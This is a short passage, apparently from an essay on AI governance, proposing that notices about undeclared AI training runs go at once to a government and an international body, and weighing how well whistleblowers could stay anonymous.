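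The safest arrangement would send short notices about undeclared runs to both bodies at the same time, so that neither could suppress them. A notice would give the run's location, approximate size and date, but not the training method. The international body could then ask for an inspection without revealing which of several people at the site had reported the run. The government might identify the source anyway, because there are so few companies and perhaps only a few dozen people who know about a secret run.
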